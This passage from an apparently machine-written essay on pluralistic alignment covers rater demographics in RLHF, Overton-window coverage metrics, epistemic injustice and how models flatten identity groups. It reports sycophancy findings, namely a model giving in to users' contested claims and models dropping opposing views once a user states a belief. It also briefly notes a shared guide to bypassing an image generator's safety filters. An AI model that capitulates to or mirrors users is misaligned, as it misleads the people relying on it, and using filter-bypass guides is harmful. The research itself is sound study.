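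Some of the disagreement was between social groups. In a statistical model that adjusted for the other recorded traits, men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people in the same group also disagreed widely. Agreement on toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real groups are much less united than the two camps in the 70–30 example.

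Ali and colleagues trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'.

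These results don't establish that White or liberal raters are better at teaching emotional awareness, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs, and its scores may fit some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the scores 85 per cent of the time, but they may have applied the same standard as the model. The experiment does show that changing the raters changes the model, but it doesn't test what happens when one group outnumbers another, because the groups supplied equal numbers of ratings.

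A further experiment compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untrained model, and averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 0.229. Majority vote reduced it by only 0.158, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Keeping every rating may have done better partly because it provided more training data. But averaging, like majority vote, produces one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so majority vote probably discards useful information. This supports the criticism of majority vote, but the experiment measured toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent the smaller group's views any better.

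*Ali* and similar experiments leave the effect of group size open. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The simulation cannot isolate the effect of size, because the groups the paper describes as a majority and two minorities each had 20 raters. A single pooled reward model agreed with one group's choices 56 per cent of the time and with the other two groups' about 40 per cent of the time. Separate reward models narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The pooled model's overall accuracy was also below chance, at 46.9 per cent.

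Even the majority can be hard to identify. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often answer without having a settled opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing these raters may reduce noise, but it may also discount a group whose members are more often unsure.

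### Who the raters are

It is hard to check whether dominant groups supply most of the choices, because developers publish little about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found that Google's first Gemini report mentions considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". The survey could not determine whether this covered preference data, and found no specific information on how Google trained or screened the people who supplied that data. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language, likewise reports that information on who annotates most reward datasets is limited.

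*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a more specific claim, that Anthropic's annotators were largely white crowd workers. The claim comes from an earlier source and is weak evidence about the people who rate current models. Public datasets don't supply the missing information. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM, which links preferences to detailed demographic information, and notes that such detail is rare.

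Ali and colleagues aimed for balance across the political spectrum, but 54 per cent of their participants were liberal or rather liberal and 19 per cent were conservative or rather conservative. In training on the full pool, liberals would outweigh conservatives by almost three to one. Only 4 per cent of participants were over 60. Under-sampling can therefore affect groups with considerable political power, as well as those critics usually have in mind.

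*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation framework that recruits people from chosen demographic groups and reweights their answers to match census data. This can correct imbalances in the traits that the census records.

### One person, one vote

A defender of equal counting can accept this arithmetic and still deny that being outnumbered is unfair. On this view, democratic equality requires giving each person the same weight, and any rule that does so will leave some people on the losing side. For the 30 raters in the example to tie with the 70, each would have to count about 2.3 times as much as a member of the larger group. Members of the larger group could reasonably ask why their judgments should count for less.

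Weighting views by numbers gives each person equal weight, which answers the complaint that a group's view appears less often simply because fewer people hold it. The very rich and small hate groups are outnumbered too, and that alone doesn't entitle them to extra weight. Anyone who wants to weight a group more heavily has to point to some further wrong, such as exclusion from the debate in which people formed their opinions. Defenders and critics of weighting by numbers can agree that under-sampling is wrong, because a 90–10 sample from a 70–30 population doesn't give each person equal weight.

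Amplification is harder to defend on these grounds. Kim and colleagues propose that a model should give each group's favourite answer at least roughly in proportion to the group's size, and prove that neither standard RLHF nor NLHF guarantees this. A rule called "random dictatorship" achieves it exactly by picking one person at random and giving that person's favourite answer. If each rater has a settled favourite, the model answers Y 30 per cent of the time under this rule, so giving everyone an equal chance of deciding does not require reducing Y to 0.13 per cent.

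A vote on a law has to produce one law, but a chatbot can give different answers in different conversations. This weakens one possible defence of majority rule, that it also treats voters equally and that democracies use it all the time. The defence is stronger where a developer needs a single policy for everyone, such as whether the model should ever help with a certain kind of request. Choosing answers at random also has a drawback, since a low-income student who asks once about paying for college would hear about the Pell Grant only if the draw selected an answer that mentioned it.

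Exact proportionality may also be impossible with the data developers usually collect, which are comparisons between pairs of answers. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of answers ties in both populations, yet Y is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of the second. A developer who has only pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations, so Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker form of proportionality.

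"Equal weight" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal votes or equal concern for people's interests. Giving each student one vote on the college chatbot leads it to mention the Pell Grant less, even though weighting each student's benefit equally would favour keeping the information. A defender can accept that result if they care about equal votes, but not if they care equally about people's interests. Caring equally about interests supports measuring how much each user has at stake. It also leaves room for remedies such as MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-served group, though these need an argument for giving that group priority.

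Ordinary preference training rarely gives each person one vote. Pooled learning counts comparisons, so people who make more of them have more influence. In the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which drew on 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more. Unless the developer adjusts for this, someone who completed 260 would have about ten times the median annotator's influence. These annotators were asked for their own opinions, but the paper notes that "preference" data often come from people applying an external rubric, and counting such labels equally does not give those people an equal say.

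## Who decides which views count as reasonable

Counting votes equally helps only the views that people had a chance to vote for. Overton pluralism makes this the main issue, because a view inside the window gets space however few people hold it, while a view outside gets none. Critics argue that discursive power largely determines which views get inside. Their argument has four steps:

1. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the views that someone has judged reasonable.
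2. Whoever makes that judgment relies partly on how many people hold a view, or on the opinion of selected judges.
3. The number of holders and the opinions of judges both depend on who has been able to speak, publish and persuade.
4. So the range of views that the system presents reflects existing discursive power.

Step 1 follows from the definition. Step 2 includes the word "partly" because evidence can also qualify an unpopular view as reasonable, though it settles little in disputes about values. Selected judges are common in practice, but they are not always the raters. Ziems and colleagues note that clients and project managers often choose which values the raters' labels should prioritise. Step 3 is more contested and rests mainly on the work of three thinkers.

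### Speaking, publishing and persuading

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, writing between 1929 and 1935, argued that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force. He called this kind of leadership hegemony. In his account, schools, churches and newspapers spread a view of the world that suits the ruling class, until it becomes "common sense" even to people it disadvantages. If Gramsci is right, a poll of which views people find reasonable partly measures how successfully these institutions have spread that view.

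In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) applies this idea to language models, arguing that they reflect the ruling class's outlook because profit-seeking companies train them. The evidence for this claim is thin. Training GPT-2, an early model, on Trotskyist texts changed how closely it associated a few hand-picked pairs of words, such as "communism" and "authoritarianism". This suggests that training texts can shift a model's political associations, but not that companies shift them towards their own class interests. Kronlund-Drouault also concedes that the theory does not explain political conflicts over gender.

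In her 1990 essay *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the US philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that subordinated groups often form "subaltern counterpublics", separate arenas where they work out their own account of their interests before taking it to everyone else. One of her examples is domestic violence, which most Americans once regarded as a private matter. The feminists who disagreed were a small minority. They developed their case in their own journals, bookshops and meetings, then argued it in public until other people accepted domestic violence as a common concern. If a survey before that campaign had counted views as reasonable only above a certain level of support, it would probably have excluded theirs.

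The example supports step 3 but also limits it, since a group with little discursive power widened the range. Fraser adds that some counterpublics are themselves undemocratic, so a view is not reasonable just because it comes from one.

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak doubts that the least powerful people can get even this far. *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) examines the colonial debate about sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. British officials said they were rescuing the women, and Indian defenders of the practice claimed that the women wanted to die. Spivak finds no testimony from the widows. She later explained that by "speaking" she meant an exchange that requires a listener, so a person can talk without speaking in this sense. An Overton-pluralistic answer based on that debate would present both sides and look balanced, but it would leave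 out the widows' own views.

Fraser and Spivak suggest different remedies. On Fraser's account, developers could find missing views in a group's own media and meetings. Spivak's account implies that some views have left no text to find, so developers would have to ask people directly, and might still misunderstand the answers.

### Views that are rare because they are wrong

A defender of pluralistic alignment can accept all this and reply that any range of views needs a boundary. An answer that listed every view anyone holds about immigration would be useless. Some views, such as the claim that vaccines contain tracking chips, are also rare because people have examined them and found them false.

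The number of people who hold a view can be evidence for it. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time, which illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. But if all 101 copy their answer from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, so is the majority. The more a few powerful speakers shape everyone's opinion, the weaker a view's popularity is as evidence for it. The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, which some disputes about values may lack.

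Rarity alone therefore justifies neither excluding a view nor including it. The claim about tracking chips has been examined and refuted, while the feminist view of domestic violence had not yet been properly examined when it was rare. A developer could check whether the opponents of a rare view have answered it or only ignored it.

Members of a small hate group will also say that nobody gave them a fair hearing. The philosopher John Rawls offered a moral test that does not depend on how many people hold a view. He counted people as reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them when others do. This test would exclude the hate group and admit the early feminists. But someone still has to apply it, so it again relies on the selected judges of step 2.

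Step 4 is too strong if it means that the range of reasonable views must always reflect discursive power, because whoever builds the range can look for missing views and add them. To show that a particular range is unfair, a critic has to identify a missing view and explain why it should be included.

### How researchers build the range

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for comparing a model's answer with a reference set of views that people support. If *O<sub>M</sub>* is the set of views in the answer and *O<sub>H</sub>* is the reference set, then

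Coverage = |*O<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *O<sub>H</sub>*| / |*O<sub>H</sub>*|

Validity = |*O<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *O<sub>H</sub>*| / |*O<sub>M</sub>*|.

Coverage is the share of reference views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's views that appear in the reference set. Without a check on validity, a model could raise its coverage by listing every view it could generate.

Both scores depend on who compiled the reference set. Suppose it contains three views on immigration, which are that the country should admit fewer people, more people or the same number. It leaves out a fourth view, that arguing over numbers distracts from how the country treats the immigrants it already has. One model gives only those three views, and another gives all four.

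| | Fourth view missing from the reference set | Fourth view included |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gives three views** | Coverage 100%, validity 100% | Coverage 75%, validity 100% |
| **Model gives four views** | Coverage 100%, validity 75% | Coverage 100%, validity 100% |

With the incomplete reference set, the model that leaves out the fourth view gets a perfect score, and the one that includes it loses a quarter of its validity. A developer who trained a model to raise these scores would teach it to repeat the omission.

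*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OvertonBench, a benchmark whose reference views came from a survey of 1,208 English speakers in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions with a short statement of their own view, then rated how well answers from eight language models represented that view and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people in that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

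The eight models, from 2024 and 2025, covered 35 to 41 per cent of viewpoints on average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 17 per cent. Combining the best answers from all eight covered only 69 per cent.

These scores count every viewpoint equally, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a version weighted by how many participants held each one. On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that included only two of these, the case for stricter laws (held by 61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent), would score 33 per cent without weights and 66 per cent with them.

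On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical model that covered only the largest group's view on each question. They often missed that view, so they were not simply presenting it and leaving out the others. People in a large group may also disagree about whether an answer represents them, which would make their view harder to cover. On the 15 questions about US politics, however, the models tended to favour popular viewpoints.

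OvertonBench counted every group that its algorithm found as part of the Overton window, so it did not need a panel to decide which views were reasonable. Which views counted depended instead on who was recruited and how the algorithm grouped them. Only about 60 people answered each question, so a group making up 1 per cent of the population would have had no participant on more than half of the questions. People who don't speak English could not take part. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "situated measures, not universal truths".

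In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) drew opinions from about 1,200 existing threads on Reddit forums about economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and uses a language model to judge which of these opinions an answer expresses. In a check on 100 cases, the model's judgements matched those of human raters 80 per cent of the time. Most of the errors came from counting an opinion as expressed when the answer contained a subtly different one on the same topic. Such an error could credit a model with an unfamiliar view when its answer contained only a more familiar one.

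The main finding is that coverage falls once a user reveals a belief, because models suppress opposing views. Models also become worse at judging what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent.

A peer reviewer objected that Reddit's users are heavily male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. The reviewer also argued that an Overton window should depend on how common each view is, whereas PluralEval mostly treats rare and popular opinions alike. Mundada and colleagues replied that recent research on language models usually defines the window without such weights. Another reviewer wanted evidence that people see high-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues answered that raters could judge this only if they already knew all the viewpoints.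 For the same reason, a panel of raters may not notice that a marginalised group's view is missing.

Other projects draw on still narrower sets of people. *DOCKET* (2026) uses comments filed on proposed US regulations, about a dozen for each proposal, and *PerSpectra* combines Reddit discussions with Kialo, a website for structured debates. Filing a regulatory comment takes time and some knowledge of procedure, so these sources are unlikely to include the people Spivak had in mind. Grouping similar views can narrow the range further. *DOCKET* uses a language model to merge about 78 framings of each proposal into about 25, and a distinctive argument could disappear if it is wrongly merged with a familiar one.

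A language model can also write the reference views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering perspectives that a machine generated and people later reviewed. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on a test of coverage than a 20-billion-parameter model without this training. But reviewers can remove a bad view more easily than they can notice that another is missing.

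Models are also poor at producing unusual answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five models with people on creative tasks. When the task was to think of new uses for everyday objects, the models' answers came close to an average of 35 per cent of the human answers in a reference sample, while an equally large sample of other people's answers came close to 89 per cent. The models fell furthest behind on the least typical answers. The study tested creativity rather than opinions, so it doesn't show that models omit marginalised views, but it is a reason not to rely on a model alone to list them. A more direct test would build a separate reference set for each social group, as Wu and Bodhwani's framework allows, and compare how much of each set a model covers.

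### Coverage and the appearance of neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with ratings from an earlier study in which people judged how politically slanted models' answers were. The two studies shared seven models and 15 questions. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, 36 per cent, and was rated the second most slanted model in the earlier study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can appear neutral by giving one vague, centrist answer that omits minority views.

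If they are right, training a model to look neutral could narrow the range of views it presents. But seven models is a small sample. Even if coverage and perceived neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The earlier study also measured slant only between Democrats and Republicans, so its scale could not capture a view that neither party holds.

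All seven models seemed to lean towards the Democrats. This complicates Kronlund-Drouault's claim that models express a ruling class's outlook, unless that outlook is closer to one party's than to the other's.

### Who writes the scoring rules

People's standards also enter through the rubric, the written criteria for scoring a model's answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes a rubric for conversations in which a user insists on a contested claim without offering new evidence. Scorers call a change in the model's position principled if it rests on new evidence, a new argument or a value not yet considered, and capitulation if the model simply gives in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of 198 such conversations, and scorers judged only 18 per cent of its revisions principled.

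The paper then criticises its own rubric, because scorers can disagree about what counts as a good reason. Suppose a model advises a woman to move her father into a care home. She replies that in her community elders live with their families, and the model revises its advice. A scorer who accepts only published research as a reason would record a capitulation, while one who accepts a community's traditions would record a principled change. The paper argues that a rubric written by researchers in machine learning and philosophy will make those researchers' standards the default. This is a prediction, because the experiment used only one rubric. Researchers could test it by asking people from several traditions to score the same conversations.

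The paper proposes three remedies, modelled on the three forms of pluralism. Evaluators could use a panel that spans the reasonable standards, publish a separate score for each standard, or weight the standards by how common they are among the system's users. Using a panel still requires someone to decide which standards are reasonable, and weighting by users favours large groups. Separate scores show how much a result depends on the standard, but someone still has to choose which standards to include.

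Some standards are still better than others. A rubric that prefers clinical trials to personal testimony is well justified when the question is how much of a drug is safe. The criticism applies better to questions like the one about the care home, where research can estimate the risk of a fall but cannot determine how much living with family matters.

### Views available only on request

Steerable pluralism lets a group ask for its view when the model's default answer leaves it out, which seems to avoid the problem of deciding which views count as reasonable. But the model still gives the default answer until someone asks, and that answer may be much closer to another group's view.

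Wu and Bodhwani's measure of successful steering illustrates the problem. It is

Δ<sub>*g*</sub> = *D*(*P*<sub>0</sub>, *P<sub>H</sub><sup>g</sup>*) − *D*(*P*<sub>*s*=*g*</sub>, *P<sub>H</sub><sup>g</sup>*).

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the model's default distribution of answers, *P*<sub>*s*=*g*</sub> is its distribution when set to group *g*, *P<sub>H</sub><sup>g</sup>* is the group's own distribution, and *D* measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose the default is 0.1 away from citizens' answers and 0.5 away from recent immigrants' answers, and steering the model to either group brings it to 0.1 away from that group's answers. The measure is then 0 for citizens and 0.4 for immigrants. Steering appears to do more for immigrants, but only because the default was so much further from their answers. Publishing each group's distance from the default would show this.

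To ask, a user also has to know that the setting exists, find a label that fits, and perhaps reveal something about themselves to the company. An undocumented immigrant may have good reason not to reveal it. The setting doesn't affect what other people read, so a citizen who never asks for immigrants' views may never come across them.

A defender can reply that every system needs some default, and that one close to most users' views saves the most effort. If nine users in ten are citizens, only one in ten needs to change a default that suits citizens. This is a reasonable argument from convenience, but the same people have to make the change every time. A developer could instead present a range of views by default and offer single perspectives on request. Minority users would then no longer start from someone else's answer, but the developer would again have to decide which views to include.

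Models may also steer themselves toward a user's views without being asked. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage of views falls when a user reveals a belief, which suggests that people can miss opposing views just by mentioning their own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that a system that mirrors every user could reproduce a population's whole range of views without showing any user a view other than their own.

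### When oppression shapes what people want

Asking every group for its views and recording them accurately may not be enough. If power shapes what people want, as Lukes argues, their answers may express adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were generally more deprived than widowers, but only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. A developer who relied on such answers might conclude that widows had little to complain about.

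One response is to give adapted preferences less weight. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes judging people's situations against a list of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people say they want these. This approach would have identified the widows' deprivation. But someone has to write the list, and people who reject an item on it may feel that outsiders have overruled them.

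The feminist philosopher Uma Narayan raises the charge of paternalism in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), which discusses women in a Muslim community in Old Delhi who veil. She argues that these women know the disadvantages of veiling, also see its benefits, and are making a choice under constraint. If a developer discounted such women's judgments as adapted to their constraints, the women would lose their say and still face the constraints.

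Suppose a rater in a place where few women control money prefers an answer that tells a wife to leave the finances to her husband. Her rating wouldn't show whether she believes this is right, thinks any other advice would put the wife in danger, or has never considered an alternative. Serene Khader, who also works on adaptive preferences, recommends that those who suspect a preference is adaptive talk with people about what they want, instead of deciding for them. A developer could give the rater's judgment full weight and also ask which answer she would prefer if money and safety were not obstacles. If she chooses a different answer, the developer could include both in the range. This would not detect a preference so deeply adapted that she cannot imagine wanting anything else.

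Privilege shapes preferences too. Citizens who have never needed a visa may find strict immigration rules natural, partly because those rules have never affected them. A developer who discounts adapted preferences only among oppressed people would further reduce the influence of groups that already have less of it.

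## Epistemic injustice in how AI presents viewpoints

An AI's answer can include a group's view in wording that keeps readers from taking it seriously. Most writers on AI who study this problem borrow their terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which describes two ways of wronging people as knowers.

**Testimonial injustice** occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give the speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial in Alabama for raping a white woman, testifies truthfully. Her injuries suggest a left-handed attacker, and Robinson cannot use his left arm, but the white jury convicts him.

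**Hermeneutical injustice** occurs when a gap in shared concepts stops people from understanding a group's experience. Carmita Wood worked in a nuclear physics department at Cornell University until a professor's persistent sexual advances drove her out. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted way to explain why she had left, and the state rejected her claim. In 1975, women planning a public meeting about such behaviour needed a name for it and chose "sexual harassment". According to Fricker, the professor lacked the concept too, but the gap harmed only Wood.

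Kristie Dotson (2011) argues in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* that speakers depend on an audience willing and able to understand them. An audience can fail them through "pernicious ignorance", a predictable gap in its knowledge that does harm. Sometimes it doesn't recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything. In other cases, which Dotson calls testimonial smothering, speakers hold back. Joly Chock and Matheson explain in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* that they do so because of a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand or misapply what they say. For example, a Black woman might not tell white colleagues about violence at home if she expects them to treat it as proof of a stereotype about Black men, and what she holds back never enters a training corpus.

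Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, build on Fricker but acknowledge the criticism that she neglected Black feminist scholars who had already explored similar ideas. For example, Black women brought several of the early US lawsuits that established sexual harassment as sex discrimination, and a history that stresses a general lack of words for it can leave out what they already understood. The criticism also affects the remedy, because a concept nobody has must be created, but if a group already has one that outsiders ignore, the outsiders have to start listening. Kay and colleagues call this failure to listen "willful hermeneutical ignorance", a term they take from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus.

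### Credibility excess

People can also trust a speaker more than they should, which is called a **credibility excess**. Fricker thought this was not usually a testimonial injustice. The philosopher José Medina replied that credibility is comparative, so trusting one side of a dispute too much can mean trusting the other too little.

Kay and colleagues apply this idea to machines. They cite a US parole board that refused to release a prisoner after COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, scored him as high-risk. He gave officials evidence that the assessment was wrong, but they kept him in prison. The officials need not have been prejudiced against him personally, because trusting the program too much would have had the same effect.

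*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons why people trust language models too much. People expect machines to be objective, and chatbots converse as if they were people. The reputation of the companies that sell them adds to this trust, as does a cultural association between AI and whiteness.

### Four kinds of injustice in generative AI

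Kay and colleagues distinguish four kinds of epistemic injustice, two of which concern whom people believe. **Amplified testimonial injustice** occurs when a model repeats prejudiced accounts from its training data to a large audience. Their example is a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In January 2023, NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 prompts based on false stories, and ChatGPT repeated the falsehood in 80 of its responses. GPT-4 did so in all 100 when NewsGuard repeated the test that March. One story said that bereaved parents from the Parkland school shooting were paid "crisis actors". Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this was only a simulation. NewsGuard also asked for the falsehoods, so the test is better evidence of what those models would write on request than of what they would write unprompted.

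**Manipulative testimonial injustice** occurs when people deliberately use a model to discredit others. Users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to bypassing the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. The investigative group Bellingcat confirmed that the tool could produce antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist images. Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. Kay and colleagues mention a congressional candidate in Missouri who falsely claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake.

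The other two kinds concern understanding and access to knowledge. **Generative hermeneutical ignorance** occurs when a model lacks the cultural knowledge to represent people's experiences. The example is a set of imaginary historical selfies made with the image generator Midjourney, in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors grin at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztecs. A blogger noticed the pattern in a single slideshow, so the example illustrates the concept but doesn't show how common the problem is.

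**Hermeneutical access injustice** occurs when people get worse information because of who they are. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes, its answers depended on the language of the question. It gave lower average figures in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for an attack on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower figures in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli attacks. Speakers of languages with little training text are especially exposed to such errors. However, Fricker distinguishes the unfair distribution of information from epistemic injustice proper, so this category extends her theory.

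### How wording can discount a view

In these cases the output is false, hateful or distorted. A balanced answer can discount a group even if every sentence in it is defensible. Suppose a parent asks whether a young autistic child should have intensive behavioural therapy, which rewards some behaviours and discourages others. A model might answer:

> Experts say that early therapy improves language and reduces problem behaviours, and many parents agree. However, some activists claim that it may be harmful.

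It could also report the same disagreement this way:

> Clinicians and many parents report gains in language, which some trials support. Many autistic adults who had the therapy say it taught them to hide distress and to stop stimming, the repetitive movements they use to stay calm. Few trials have measured distress, so it is unclear how common this harm is.

Both answers include the case for and against the therapy, so a simple measure of coverage would score them equally. But the first answer describes the therapy's supporters by their knowledge and its critics by their politics. "Activists" omits that many of these critics had the therapy themselves, and "claim" suggests more doubt than "say". The first answer also hedges the harm with "some" and "may" but states the benefit without qualification.

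The first answer also puts the objection last, after "however", so it reads like an exception to a settled view. The second answer starts with clinicians too, but it then gives the autistic adults' reasons and identifies what the trials haven't measured.

"Problem behaviours" assumes that the movements are a problem, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Without the word "stimming", or an explanation of what the movements are for, a parent may not understand the objection. This omission is closer to hermeneutical injustice, whereas the attribution and hedging affect credibility. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025) warns that researchers who translate a community's terms into their own similarly risk devaluing the concepts its members use to understand their lives.

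Under Fricker's definition, an AI commits an injustice only when it gives people less credibility than they are due, so it can still trust experts more where they know more. Here, that means relying on controlled trials for the therapy's average effect on language, and on autistic adults for what the therapy felt like.

Developers could check for unfair discounting by keeping the evidence for a view the same and changing only the group said to hold it. If the model then switches from "say" to "claim", it is responding to the group's identity. Developers could also ask readers how credible they find each view after reading the answer. OvertonBench's ratings would let autistic participants rate the first answer poorly, but would not show whether other readers had discounted autistic people's views.

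### How models portray groups

A model may also misrepresent what members of a group think. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Wang and colleagues then told four language models to answer as someone with each identity, and collected 100 responses for each combination of model, identity and question.

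They used six measures of whether a model's responses were closer to what group members said or to outsiders' imitations. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for a question about what it is like to have a given identity in American society, and 48 for two questions about politics. The table shows how often the models' responses were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Identity | Life in American society | Political opinions |
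|---|---|---|
| **White person** | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| **Person with impaired vision** | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| **Non-binary person** | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models also resembled outsiders in 27 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its view of immigration was different partly because it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. But the effect did not appear on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

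*Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises this research as showing that misportrayal affects marginalised identities most. The table's first column doesn't support that, because the highest count is for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest the effect depends on who writes about a group. White people rarely mention their own race, so text that mentions it often comes from others, and outsiders also write a lot about non-binary and blind people. Their argument that misportrayal does more harm to marginalised groups rests instead on a history of others speaking for them. For example, caregivers' calls for medical treatment have overshadowed many autistic people's preference for inclusion and less stigma.

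Wang and colleagues also found that all four models flattened groups on nearly every measure, meaning that a model's responses for a group varied less than its members' own answers. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. When describing life as a non-binary person, models often mentioned people ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", although one human participant used both "he" and "they".

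The suggested cause of this lack of variety is that training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made its responses incoherent before they became as varied as people's. Replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought responses closer to what Black participants said, but did not help consistently for White identities. When the aim was only to produce a wide range of ideas, demographic labels were unnecessary, and random everyday personas usually worked best. A developer building an Overton-pluralistic system could therefore look for more views without asking the model to impersonate social groups.

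Wang and colleagues ran their models in mid-2023 but expected the problems to persist in newer models trained in the same way. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found severe flattening in GPT-4 and Llama's 405-billion-parameter model. In 40 per cent of the demographic subgroups in a US election survey, more than 95 per cent of members shared the same opinion on abortion. In both models' simulations, this was true of 80 per cent of subgroups. A model can give a group's most common answer correctly and still leave out most of the group's disagreement.

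*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that when five models simulated people from different racial and ethnic groups, the simulated Hispanic and Middle Eastern people described themselves in less varied terms than the others did. Up to 10.5 per cent of the Hispanic self-descriptions were not in English, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for the other groups.

A 2026 study, *Before You Poll with LLMs*, suggests that stereotypes also affect much newer models. It measured how briefing material shifted the views of simulated Democrats and Republicans on statements such as that the other party's supporters "just don't know enough". The views simulated by GPT-5.1 shifted by +0.24, the opposite direction from real people's, while those simulated by Gemini shifted by −0.34, close to the human result. On the same statements about the partisans' own party, Gemini's results shifted the wrong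 way, by +0.42, and GPT-5.1's shifted the right way but too far, by −1.09. The study attributes both failures to fixed ideas of how partisans behave. Supporters of the two main US parties are hardly marginalised, so this is evidence of stereotyping in general.

These studies of newer models test variety and stereotypes, but they do not repeat the comparison between members and outsiders. A fair test also depends on who judges the portrayals. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) relied on caregivers and specialists, whose judgments may differ from those of people with Down syndrome.

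The evidence is not all negative. *SimBench* (2025) describes research on how faithfully models simulate people as mixed. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) sets out when a model might estimate a group's judgments better than human annotators can. If *k* estimates are averaged, their expected squared error is

*B*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*,

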